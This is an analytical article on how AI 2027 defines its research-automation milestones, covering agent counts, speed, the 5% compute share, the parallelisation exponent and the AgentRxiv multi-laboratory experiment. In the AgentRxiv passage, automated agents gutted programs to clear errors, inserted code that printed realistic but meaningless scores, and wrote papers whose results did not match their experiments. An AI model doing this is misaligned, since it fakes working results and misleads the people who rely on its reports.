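# Copy counts, speed and compute share in the definitions of AI research milestones

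## The milestones, their deployment terms and the progress multiplier

Some AI forecasts set out milestones in the automation of AI research and give each a speedup, which is how many times faster the research would go once a company had reached that milestone. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is based on such a forecast. In the scenario, AI systems at a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, take over first the programming and then the rest of the company's research. The definitions and numbers are in two supplements. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the first milestone, the "superhuman coder", would arrive. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed it would arrive in March 2027 and estimated how long the company would then need to reach superintelligence, with a median of about one year and wide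 error margins.

The definition of "superhuman coder" includes a level of skill and three deployment terms: how many copies of the system the company can run, how fast each one works, and how much of the company's computing power they may use. How much these terms matter depends on how AI research works and how one measures its pace.

### The research loop

AI research at a large company is mostly experimental. Researchers write code to test an idea for a better training method, run it on the company's chips for hours or weeks, and use the results to decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection covers thinking up ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply. Implementation covers writing the code, running the experiment and monitoring it. They call skill at selection "research taste", which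 they describe as how fast a researcher learns from experiments.

In the typical month they describe, most of the company's computing power goes into one large training run, and a number of teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week and, between those, even smaller warm-up runs to test and debug its code. Ideas that work at the smallest scale move up to the next, and the best end up in the large run. The chips are rarely idle, because while one team is writing code, another team's experiment is running.

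A model that Lifland wrote in early 2024 breaks the loop down further. *Pseudocode for the model* starts from a pool of 10,000 candidate experiments and estimates how many weeks each would take to design, to design software for, to program, to run and to analyse. It also gives each experiment an expected factor by which it would improve the efficiency of the company's algorithms. In this model, a system that can only code shortens the software design and the programming. It does little to shorten the running time, except where closer monitoring lets a team stop a run early, and it doesn't help the team choose which of the 10,000 experiments to run on its chips.

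Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate implementation first, because coding data are plentiful and it is easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running. Their first milestone is therefore a superhuman coder, which in their main case does not automate research as a whole. Elite human scientists still decide what to investigate, and each manages a large team of AI agents that carries out those decisions.

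### Software progress and growth in compute

Research of this sort is one of two routes to more capable AI, and the other is using more chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the two "software" and "hardware", where software means the algorithms and data that convert compute into capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the traditional measure of software progress, which is whether a developer needs less training compute to reach the same level of capability. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, count as software every source of progress other than additional compute, including fine-tuning and the scaffolding code around a model. They give software progress two inputs, cognitive labour and compute for experiments. Because experiments need compute, a company's stock of chips can determine how fast its algorithms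 improve, even if that stock stays constant.

METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term "effective compute" for a single figure that combines increases in compute with improvements in algorithms. If a later model uses twice the compute of an earlier one, and its algorithms need half the compute for the same performance, the effective scale-up is fourfold.

AI 2027's speedups apply to software alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold compute nearly fixed because feedback is quicker for software. A company can use a better algorithm to train its next model almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms supplied half of AI progress in 2024 and compute the other half. If so, making software progress five times as fast while compute kept growing at its old pace would make overall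 AI progress only three times as fast, since (5 + 1) / 2 = 3.

### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland call their speedup the "AI R&D progress multiplier". They define it by comparing two versions of the leading AI project, one that uses AI as normal to speed up its algorithmic progress and one that may not. They also limit how much either version may scale up its compute; they suggest about 1%, with the largest training run also growing by no more than 1%. The multiplier is the number of weeks the version without AI needs to match the algorithmic progress that the version with AI makes in one week.

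"Without AI" needs some interpretation, because AI research always involves AI. The test excludes help from AIs later than 2024, but it lets the unaided project use AI in a "static role". The project may use a model to generate synthetic training data, to train a smaller model by distillation, or as the object of an experiment. It may not use one to think up, rank or implement experiments, or to improve the training process, which is the work that human researchers do.

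The human workforce in the comparison is also hypothetical. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the without-AI project the researchers and compute that OpenBrain would have had if growth trends had continued with no automation, and they measure every company against that baseline, whatever its own staff. If a company were instead measured against its own remaining staff, automating its research and dismissing half its researchers would make its multiplier rise sharply even though the AI had not changed. An influx of chips would also distort the figure, because AIs are better placed than people to exploit a large supply of compute. They concede that the rules are inelegant and describe this one as the least bad solution they found. Because the multiplier describes an AI system set against a fixed reference company, it will not necessarily match how much faster any real company is moving than it did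 the year before.

The multiplier accounts for the slowdown caused by scarce experiment compute. It leaves out the tendency of discoveries to get harder as the easy ones run out, which Kokotajlo and Lifland include in the forecast's estimate of how long humans alone would take. It also measures all research on a single scale. A project with vast amounts of AI labour might well pursue a different agenda from a human one, but the multiplier still expresses its results as weeks of progress on the human agenda.

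The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a revision from December 2025, renames the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". The project's August 2026 update also uses a narrower measure, coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers' coding. The two measures can differ widely, because a team that writes code ten times faster still waits just as long for its experiments to finish. Kokotajlo's median for coding uplift at the time of that update was 2x, which is not comparable to the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 because the latter applies to research as a whole.

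### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland place four milestones between automated coding and superintelligence. The table lists the skill each milestone requires separately from the deployment terms in its full definition.

| Milestone | Skill | Deployment terms | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Equals the company's best coder on the coding that AI research involves | 30 times the speed; 30 times as many agents as human researchers; 5% of the company's compute | 5 |
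| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Equals the best human AI researcher at the whole job | 30 times the speed and 30 times as many agents, by reference to the SC | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies; no separate mention of compute | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best professional by twice the gap between the best and the median, at every cognitive task | None of its own; "roughly, an SAR but for every cognitive task" | 2,000 |

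The multipliers largely determine how fast the scenario moves. For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers alone would need to cross it with a fixed stock of hardware. They then ran a simulation in which a rising multiplier shortens that time. They allowed a 15% chance of no gap between the SC and the SAR, because the first superhuman coder might already be a full researcher. Otherwise, their median estimate was four years, which shrinks to about four months as the speedup climbs from 5 to 25. Their median estimates were 19 years for the next gap, from SAR to SIAR, and 95 years for the last one. The simulation shortens these to about four months and two months, respectively.

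The simulation treats the multipliers as known, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among its limitations. They write that the first multiplier, 5, "is just a guess". If the true multipliers were half as large throughout, each of these intervals would double. The intervals therefore depend a good deal on exactly what it means for a company to have "a superhuman coder".

### The superhuman coder, clause by clause

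The takeoff forecast defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that the company could run as agents on 5% of its compute budget, with 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. The agents must, on average, do the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder.

The word "could" makes the milestone a test of capacity. The company must be able to run this workforce on 5% of its compute, but it does not have to do so. The threshold is 5% because AI companies are projected to be using about that share for automated research at the time. The milestone therefore depends partly on how much compute the agents need. A model that equalled the best coder in the company would miss it if running the required number of agents took half of the company's compute.

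In the clause about numbers, an agent is a worker, which may be more than one copy of a model. A footnote lets each agent run several copies at once, in the simplest case by making many attempts at a task in parallel and keeping the best. The same counting rule applies to Kokotajlo and Lifland's projection for OpenBrain's automated researchers in 2027, which illustrates the difference between copies and agents. They expect the company to have compute equivalent to 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. They think it could use 5% of that to run 200,000 copies, which they equate with 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed, or four copies per agent. They say the 50,000 agents would be about 30 times OpenBrain's projected research staff, which implies a staff of about 1,700.

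The figure of 1,700 people is a projection in a second sense. Both the headcount and the multiplier are based on the number of researchers the company would have employed without automation, according to the authors' best projections as of 2025. Otherwise, a company could reach the milestone by firing people, since the threshold is 30 times the headcount and would fall with it.

"Speed" also has a special meaning. The definition requires the agent to complete tasks in one-thirtieth of the time, but explicitly does not require it to write or think 30 times as fast. An agent that worked at ten times the human pace could qualify if it also needed only a third as many steps, while one that wrote code 30 times as fast but spent half its time undoing its own mistakes would not. A further footnote limits the requirement to cognitive work, so time spent waiting for experiments, or on any other bottleneck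 outside the agent's own thinking, does not count. Suppose the top coder needs 60 hours to set up an experiment that then runs for 120. An agent that meets the definition sets it up in two hours, but the run still takes 120, so the whole cycle falls only from 180 hours to 122.

Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the system with the company's top coder, which sets the bar for both skill and speed. If the top coder finishes tasks three times as fast as the median colleague, an agent 30 times as fast as the top coder is 90 times as fast as the median one. The system also needs expertise diverse enough to meet the same bar, on average, against other top coders whose skills complement the first one's.

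"On average" is the loosest phrase in the definition. It allows the system to be slow at some tasks if it is fast enough at others, and according to a footnote to the short version, the AIs might not be faster and cheaper at every task. Whether a system qualifies can therefore depend on how its speed is averaged. Suppose ten coding tasks take the top coder an hour each, and an agent does nine of them in a hundredth of the time but needs the full hour for the tenth. The average of the ten speed ratios is about 90, so the agent passes easily. But it fails if total times are compared, because it takes about 65 minutes against the coder's ten hours, a ratio of about 9. Total time is usually the better guide to the pace of research, because a project isn't finished until its slowest part is done.

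The last clause limits the work to coding. In the definition's example, implementing an experiment counts but ideation and prioritisation do not. Research taste is therefore not required, though any actual superhuman coder would have some. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first one would have at least the taste of the median researcher at a frontier company. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a level nearer the 25th percentile, and they observe that if coding were the last skill to arrive, the first superhuman coder would immediately be an SAR. Their calculation for the SC excludes any help with choosing experiments, and they note that including it would raise the result.

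The definition of a superhuman coder has a skill part (code like the best, across the specialities) and a deployment part (30 times the speed, 30 times the number, on 5% of the compute). Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast treats them as separate hurdles. One of their two methods starts from an AI that scores about as well as the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. Their extrapolation of past scores put this in 2026. They then list in order the gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder, such as longer tasks, larger codebases and vaguer instructions, with the earlier gaps set at human cost and speed. Near the end comes a gap called "cost and speed", where the system must do everything it could already do, but with 30 times more agents than there are humans and each agent 30 times faster. Lifland estimated that crossing this gap at the 2024 rate of progress would take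 a median of 6.9 months, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 48. Jurkovic estimated 6 months, and professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated 13.5. They based these figures on data about how quickly a given AI capability gets cheaper. By these estimates, a company could have a system with nearly all the skill of a superhuman coder for half a year or longer before it had a superhuman coder.

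### Researchers and research engineers

The two supplements word the milestone differently. In their takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland require 30 agents for every human researcher and compare the agents' speed with that of the "top coder". Lifland and Jurkovic require 30 agents for every human research engineer and compare their speed with that of the company's "best engineer". The top coder and the best engineer are presumably the same person, but the number of researchers may differ from the number of research engineers.

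Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers in the broad sense, 400 of them research engineers. To meet the takeoff definition, it must be able to run 30,000 agents on 5% of its compute. The timelines definition requires only 12,000, so each agent can use 2.5 times as much compute. An AI of the same skill would therefore pass the timelines test first. If the 6.9 months in Lifland's estimate correspond to a 30-fold fall in cost at a steady rate, it would pass a little under two months earlier. The order would reverse if "researcher" meant only the scientists who choose the experiments and engineers outnumbered them. The mismatch is awkward because the takeoff forecast starts from the event that the timelines forecast is meant to date, but it is small compared with error bars of years.

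The choice between "researchers" and "research engineers" matters even less for the speedup. Jurkovic's median for the SC's progress multiplier was 5.5, with an 80% interval from 2 to 20, and Lifland's was 8.5, with an interval from 2.5 to 40. Both started from the reasoning behind the takeoff forecast's estimate of 5. The three forecasters largely agree, yet their estimates differ by more than the choice of term could plausibly change the multiplier.

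By December 2025 the AI Futures Project was using a third wording, which describes the SC as an AI that is as productive, on its own, as an AI project would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and existed in 30 copies. Like the timelines forecast, this wording multiplies only coders, not other researchers. It also compares output instead of counting agents, so fewer but faster agents would qualify if they got as much done, whereas the April wording required a company to be able to run that many agents at that speed.

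### What the later milestones inherit

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has the same deployment terms as the superhuman coder (SC). Its definition requires a system that equals the top human researcher across the whole job, at 30 times the speed and in 30 times the number, and refers back to the SC for what those figures mean. The 5% compute share and the footnotes on agents, headcount and waiting time probably apply too. The requirement of diverse expertise certainly does, since the definition repeats it for researchers. The SAR differs from the SC in its range of work, which also includes choosing experiments and interpreting them.

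The definition of the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is about skill, except for its last sentence, which adds the 30x speed and 30x copies. It measures skill by the value of a researcher's labour, excluding the effect of compute bottlenecks. On a logarithmic scale, the SIAR is twice as far above the best researcher as the best researcher is above the median. If the best researcher's labour is worth eight times the median's (three doublings), the SIAR's is worth 64 times the best's (six doublings). The phrase "2 doublings more" in the definition would instead give five doublings, a factor of 32, but Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate with the doubled distance.

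The deployment terms nearly disappear for artificial superintelligence. The definition first describes it as roughly an SAR for every cognitive task, and taken literally, that means the factors of 30 still apply. But the precise requirement that follows concerns only skill. It extends the SIAR's skill requirement to all cognitive work and compares the AI with each profession as a whole, rather than with one company. It is hard to say what 30 times as many agents would mean here, because "every cognitive task" has no equivalent of an AI company's research staff to count and multiply.

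The summary table at the start of the takeoff forecast makes the unevenness harder to notice. Its short definitions of the SC and the SAR both include being faster than a human and cheap enough to run in many copies, while those of the SIAR and the ASI cover only being much better than the best human. Someone who read only the table would attribute the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 to intelligence alone.

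The milestones still make sense without their deployment terms, and the AI Futures Project has since dropped some of those terms. The December 2025 version of the SAR has to match the productivity of the project's best researchers, with no requirement for 30x speed or 30x numbers. The group's main coding milestone is now the Automated Coder, and it describes the superhuman coder as "similar but somewhat stronger". But the published multipliers of 5, 25 and 250 belong to the April definitions, which include the deployment terms, and each multiplier covers the whole package. An AI that codes as well as the company's best engineer, at that engineer's pace and with one agent for each human, is not a superhuman coder. Neither is an AI that codes only as well as the median engineer but runs 30 times as fast, with 30 agents for each human. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 can't tell us how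 much either would speed up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the SC accelerates coding by "at least 30x definitionally". The multipliers don't show how much of each milestone's speedup comes from what the system can do, and how much from the assumed number and speed of its copies.

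## How copies and speed combine into research labour

For every hour that a human researcher works, 30 agents at 30 times human speed put in the equivalent of 900 hours. They would get far more done than 900 people would, but far less than a single agent working 900 times as fast. Both differences depend on how well research can be divided among workers active at the same time.

### More workers and faster workers

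Suppose a software project takes one engineer 30 days. Twenty of those days go to separate tasks that different engineers could do at the same time, such as writing loaders for different datasets. The other ten days of work have to happen in order, because the engineer can't find the second bug until the first is fixed. Thirty engineers could finish the separate tasks in two-thirds of a day, but the rest would still take ten days, so the project would go about 2.8 times as fast. One engineer working 30 times as fast would finish the whole project in a day.

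The example favours the 30 engineers by assuming they know how to split the work and never repeat any of it. Repetition is a particular problem in research. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a producer who doubles every input can at least make the same goods twice, while two teams that discover the same algorithm produce only one algorithm between them. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful things at the same time and then combine the results. This takes planning and explanation, and some researchers will have to wait for others to finish.

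Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same point with the saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month. They still see uses for extra workers when compute for experiments is scarce. A larger workforce could monitor each experiment and stop it once the next one looks more valuable, check designs more thoroughly for bugs and confounding factors, or pursue work that needs few compute-intensive experiments, such as theory. These gains are much smaller than the increase in headcount.

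A faster worker has fewer of these problems because it doesn't need to divide the project or explain it to anyone, and it can use each result in the next step. But it still has to wait for experiments to run.

### The parallelisation exponent

Forecasters usually account for the losses from parallel work by raising the number of workers to a power λ, the parallelisation exponent, which normally lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many workers make the work go twice as fast. If λ is 1, they make it go four times as fast, and if λ is 0, the extra workers add nothing. Speed needs no exponent, because doubling everyone's speed halves the time each step of the labour takes.

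It follows that *n* workers at speed *s* do as much as one worker at speed

*s* × *n*^λ.

The same labour can be expressed as a number of workers at human speed. If that number is *m*, its output *m*^λ must equal *s* × *n*^λ, which gives

*m* = *n* × *s*^(1/λ).

For 30 workers at 30 times human speed and λ = 0.5, the first formula gives 30 × √30, or about 164, and the second gives 30 × 30², or 27,000. Both measure the same amount of labour, since √27,000 is about 164. The table shows how both figures change with λ and includes a workforce of 900 at human speed for comparison.

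| λ | 30 workers at 30x, as one worker | 30 workers at 30x, as workers at human speed | 900 workers at 1x, as one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 117x | 148,000 | 15x |
| 0.5 | 164x | 27,000 | 30x |
| 0.7 | 324x | 3,900 | 117x |
| 1 | 900x | 900 | 900x |

A lower exponent makes the first figure smaller and the second larger. The less useful parallel workers are, the more of them it takes to match a fast one. A very large number of "human equivalents" can therefore reflect pessimism about parallel work, and it does not measure a speedup.

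If total worker-hours are fixed at 900 and the exponent λ is 0.5, 900 workers at human speed provide as much research labour as one worker at 30x, and 30 workers at 30x provide as much as one at 164x. A single worker at 900x provides 900 times the labour of one at human speed. A forecast that gave only the total of 900 would therefore leave the amount of labour uncertain by a factor of 30. AI 2027 avoids this by specifying the number of copies and their speed separately, at 30 and 30x. With the same λ, the speed multiplies labour by 30 and the number of copies multiplies it by about 5.5.

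The definition sets the number of agents as a multiple of the company's staff, so these figures are also multiples and don't depend on the company's size. If a company has 1,000 researchers and λ is 0.5, the labour of its 30,000 agents would equal that of 1,000 people who each worked 164 times as fast, or of 27 million people at normal speed, which is 27,000 times the staff. The multiple of 164 requires the exponent to hold only between 1,000 and 30,000 workers. The multiple of 27,000 is less certain because the exponent would have to hold up to 27 million workers, far beyond the size of any research organisation.

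In these formulas *n* counts agents, not copies of the model. Kokotajlo and Lifland project four copies per agent. If an exponent of 0.5 also applied within the agent, four copies would make it twice as fast as one copy, so it could reach 30 times human speed with each copy working at 15 times. The speed term therefore already includes some of the parallel labour in the definition.

### The forecasters' own figures

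In the April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland do not use λ for the superhuman coder. They start from the definition's 30-fold speedup and raise it because there are 30 times as many agents as human coders and every agent matches the best coder, not the average one. They then choose a round number: "Let's say it's sped up about 100x."

That is lower than λ = 0.5 would give. If the extra copies accounted for the whole increase from 30 to 100, the exponent would be about 0.35, and it must be lower if the higher skill accounted for some of the increase. In their estimate for the superhuman AI researcher, 30 times as much parallel labour counts as a factor of 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6, which would correspond to a similar exponent of about 0.32. This estimate isn't a clean measure of how well the agents work together, because it is for the pace of research as a whole and already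 allows for a shortage of computing power.

For the superhuman coder, the difference between 100 and 164 has little practical effect. In the earlier example of an experiment that takes 60 hours to set up and 120 to run, coding 100 times as fast would reduce the setup to 36 minutes and coding 164 times as fast would reduce it to 22, but the run would still take five days.

The way copies and speed combine has more effect on the estimated date of the milestone. In Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, Lifland originally based his estimate for the "cost and speed" gap on how quickly AI gets cheaper. If an agent learns to do a task with a thirtieth of the tokens (the units in which a model generates text), it finishes in a thirtieth of the time at a thirtieth of the cost. This makes the agent faster, but the company still can't afford to run more copies, because each one costs as much per hour as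 before.

A correction added in December 2025 acknowledges the mistake and says that it would have been better to reason about speed and copies. It sets the target at 27,000 times as much parallel labour, and it uses an exponent of 2 to convert speed into numbers of workers, which is the same as λ = 0.5. It then applies two past trends:

- On RE-Bench, agents came to need about a tenth as many tokens in four months. This made them ten times as fast, which counts as 100 times the parallel labour. At that rate, reaching 27,000 takes about 0.7 years.
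- In Epoch AI's data on the price of tokens, a 30-fold fall in price came with a doubling of the speed at which models generate text. An agent that generates twice as many tokens per hour also uses up half of the saving, which leaves enough for 15 times as many copies. Fifteen times the copies at twice the speed counts as 15 × 2², or 60 times the labour. The calculation allows nine months for each such gain, and the total comes to about 1.9 years.

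Lifland's published median was 6.9 months, or a little under 0.6 years, so the correction lengthens this step under either trend. It does so mainly because the company now needs extra agents as well as faster ones. The value of λ has little effect, because a higher exponent lowers the target but also makes each gain in speed count for less. With λ = 1, the same two calculations give about 1.0 and 1.5 years.

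In the RE-Bench calculation, all of the improvement comes as speed, so after 0.7 years the company has no more agents than it started with, but each is about 164 times as fast. These agents supply as much labour as the definition requires, but there are too few of them to meet the April wording. They would meet the December 2025 wording, which compares output.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent comes from economists' growth models, which use it because doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery. The AI Futures Project adopted it for its forecasts in the model announced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), where the default value for coding labour is 0.5. Tom Davidson used 0.7 in an earlier model of AI takeoff, but his central estimate is now about 0.4. He concedes that there is little evidence to settle the figure, and others have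 suggested values as low as 0.2.

This uncertainty can move a forecast by years. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering the exponent in Davidson's model from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years with the model's best-guess settings, and by two years with its aggressive settings, which reach full automation much sooner.

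One reason for the disagreement is that data on human researchers mix several effects. When a field grows quickly, it has to hire less able people and pay higher salaries, so output per person and per dollar falls even if nobody duplicates anyone's work. Copies of a model don't get less able as their number grows. Researchers in a growing field may also have to share scarce equipment. An exponent estimated from their output would include the effect of that shortage, so a forecast that also limited experiment compute separately would count it twice.

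One exponent is also unlikely to hold for every size of workforce. At λ = 0.4, 1,000 researchers do only as much as one researcher of average skill working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe of a whole AI company. But the same exponent implies that 1,000 researchers do as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which is much easier to accept. The superhuman coder's definition compares a company's staff with a workforce 30 times as large, so the relevant exponent is the one for workforces larger than the company's present staff, where there is even less experience to go on.

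Trammell objects that a constant exponent, however low, lets a company progress as fast as it likes by adding enough workers. In his example, no number of today's engineers could raise a robot factory's productivity enough to double its output in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. The 30-day software project had a similar limit. It would take at least ten days with any number of engineers, so adding people could at most triple its speed.

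He proposes adding a second quantity to the models, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let a group divide work, coordinate it and recombine the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. In his model, whichever is scarcer, the research workforce or this technology, limits the labour a company can use. If a company's tools let it use only ten times its present workforce, AI 2027's 30-fold increase in agents would count as a 10-fold increase, and with λ = 0.5 the total would fall from 164 to about 95. The conversion to 27,000 workers at human speed would be impossible, since no number of slow workers could match the fast ones.

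Trammell thinks this limit has seldom mattered because the tools for working together improved quickly enough to keep up with the supply of researchers. If he is right, history offers little evidence of where the limit lies. A company that suddenly acquired 30 times as many workers could reach it without warning. Better tools can raise the limit, but developing them takes research and time.

### An experiment with three laboratories

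Some experimental evidence on AI researchers working in parallel comes from *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), which compared three automated laboratories with one. Each laboratory was a group of AI agents, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, that read papers, planned and ran experiments and wrote up the results without human help. The laboratories looked for prompting techniques that would raise the score of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without any such technique, GPT-4o mini scored 70.2%.

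The three laboratories had identical settings and the same goal. They posted their papers to a shared server, where the others could read them immediately, but nothing coordinated what each one worked on.

| | One laboratory | Three laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers produced | 40 | 120 |
| Best accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Cost | $92.0 | $279.6 |
| Elapsed time | 50.6 hours | 42.4, 57.3 and 64.0 hours |

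Tripling the number of papers, and the cost, raised the best score by 1.6 percentage points, or eight problems out of 500. Some of that may be luck, because the best of 120 attempts will tend to beat the best of 40 even if no laboratory benefits from another's work. The average gain was slightly smaller, from 77.4% for three further runs of a single laboratory to 78.7% for the three that worked together. Schmidgall and Moor attribute part of the inefficiency to laboratories trying similar ideas before they had access to each other's results.

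The parallel laboratories look much better on speed. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. Seven is probably the count for each laboratory, which would make about 21 papers in total. Each paper took about 7% longer than in the single laboratory, so the parallel laboratories reached that score roughly three times as soon. Taken at face value, that gives an exponent of about 1, which means no loss from working in parallel. The final scores suggest a far lower exponent. A plausible explanation for the difference is that there were plenty of untried ideas at the start, but by the end all the laboratories were close to the most that prompting could do for GPT-4o mini.

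Schmidgall and Moor also repeated the single-laboratory experiment without letting the laboratory read its own earlier papers. Its accuracy levelled off after about ten papers and never rose above 73.8%, compared with 78.2% for the laboratory that could build on its past work. Attempts that can't draw on one another resemble the work of many laboratories running in parallel without communicating. On this task, attempts that built on earlier ones gained more than twice as much over the starting score as isolated attempts did, which supports the view that working in sequence matters. The test was small, though, and covered one narrow problem with models far weaker than current ones.

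The experiment can't provide a value for λ, because that would require comparing the three laboratories with a single one that worked three times as fast and wrote 120 papers one after another in the same time. Schmidgall and Moor's longest sequence was 40 papers.

People also had to inspect each program and its output by hand before accepting an accuracy figure, because some of the papers reported results that didn't match the experiments. In some cases, the system's repair routine had removed the central part of a program to get rid of an error, and had added code that printed realistic but meaningless scores. A company that ran 30 times as many agents would have many more results to check, and if its human staff did the checking, the agents would have to wait for the staff.

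Trammell writes that the limits on parallel research have "barely been studied" and suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. They could then see at what size the agents start mostly repeating each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Using a fixed period helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the tendency of discoveries to get harder over time, two effects that the AgentRxiv results don't clearly distinguish.

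### Copies of one model and a varied staff

Even a good estimate of λ for human researchers might not apply to AI, because human colleagues differ in training, habits and opinions, while an AI workforce may consist largely of copies of one model. Kokotajlo and Lifland worry that such copies would share blind spots. If an agent is stuck, another copy may overlook the same thing, though the agent could still ask the company's human staff. They allow for shared blind spots to reduce the superhuman coder's speedup by up to 20%, and the superhuman AI researcher's by more.

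Suppose each engineer misses a certain kind of bug one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, two engineers checking the same code will both miss it only one time in a hundred. If two copies of a model have the same miss rate but always miss the same bugs, they will both miss it one time in ten, and so will 30 copies. Running the copies faster doesn't lower that rate.

Trammell considers lack of variety a severe limitation of current systems. He argues that even if every instance of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, were as clever as Einstein, their biases would still be closely correlated. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Bohr.

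Copies should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new instance can start with the same weights and context as the others, so it doesn't need time to learn what they know. Instances can also share code, experiment logs and results in a form they can all read. Trammell thinks that replacing human researchers with AI could therefore bring a large one-time increase in the number of workers who can usefully collaborate. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

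These differences could make the exponent for AI workers either higher or lower than the one for people, but the AI Futures Model adds human and AI coding labour together and applies a single exponent to the total. AI 2027's definition of the superhuman coder requires diverse expertise, so the agents can do the work of different specialists, but because they are copies they could still make the same mistakes in every speciality.

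## What the five per cent compute share does

A company can always run more copies of a model, or faster ones, by giving them more chips. AI 2027's definition of the superhuman coder limits this by confining the whole AI workforce to 5% of the company's compute, so the model must also take little compute to run. Whether a model meets the milestone also depends on the company, because 5% of a large stock of chips runs more agents than 5% of a small one. The limit leaves the other 95% for experiments, training and customers, so the company can run its AI researchers without deep cuts to its research.

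### Where the figure comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland took the 5% from a projection of how much of their compute companies would use for automated research by the time of the superhuman coder. They don't argue that it is the best share, or the smallest that would work. The projection comes from another AI 2027 supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which divides a leading company's compute among six uses and estimates how the shares would change up to the end of 2027.

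| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI research workers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, around when the share of compute for AI workers rises from 4% to 6%. The 5% figure is presumably a round number between the two. Dean expected the share to grow from 1% in 2024 as companies ran more copies for each employee and let each copy use more compute. The growth stops at 6% because a larger AI workforce would leave a company with more labour than it could use and too little compute for experiments. Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast".

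Experiments get much less than the 95% that the definition sets aside. In early 2027 they get 14% of the total, while training runs and synthetic data take more than half. By the end of the year, the stock of chips has more than doubled and experiments get 35% of it, over five times as many chips as before. The share for AI workers stays the same. So Dean expects a company with abundant AI labour to put most of its new chips into experiments.

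The 5% also covers only a small part of the compute that runs models. Serving customers, generating synthetic data and monitoring together use another 50% in early 2027.

### Ten chips per agent

Kokotajlo and Lifland project that the company will have 10 million H100-equivalent chips in 2027. Five per cent of them, or 500,000, would run the 200,000 copies that make up its 50,000 agents, so each agent would have ten chips. Each copy would generate about 400 tokens a second.

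A speed of 400 tokens a second roughly matches the factor of 30. Dean equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which puts a person at ten words a second. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, 400 tokens a second is 300 words a second, or 30 times human speed. The definition is based on finished tasks, though, so an agent's four copies presumably make up for time lost to mistakes.

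In general, if a company has *C* chips and *R* researchers, the definition lets each agent use at most

0.05 × *C* / (30 × *R*) = *C* / (600 × *R*) chips.

The company in AI 2027 has about 1,670 researchers and about 6,000 chips for each of them, which gives the limit of ten chips per agent. If another company had the same model and the same staff but only 1 million chips, 5% of its compute would run 5,000 agents, or three per researcher. It would need half of its compute to run the required 50,000, so it wouldn't have a superhuman coder, even though its model is identical. It would have one if it employed only 167 researchers.

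A company that buys chips faster than it hires people moves closer to the milestone without improving its model. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites staff growth at OpenAI of about 2.3-fold a year. If both rates held, chips per employee would rise by about half every year, as would the number each agent could use.

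The baseline for the progress multiplier is always OpenBrain's projected staff and compute, so the model in the example would have the same multiplier at both companies, even though it is a superhuman coder at only one of them.

The compute share also sets a maximum price for AI labour. Dean projects that the leading company will spend $100 billion on compute in 2027. Five per cent of this is $5 billion, or $100,000 a year for each of the 50,000 agents. Each agent does in a year what would take the top coder 30 years, so the company can pay at most about $3,300 for AI work equivalent to a year of the top coder's. At a company with the same staff and a tenth of the compute budget, the limit is about $330.

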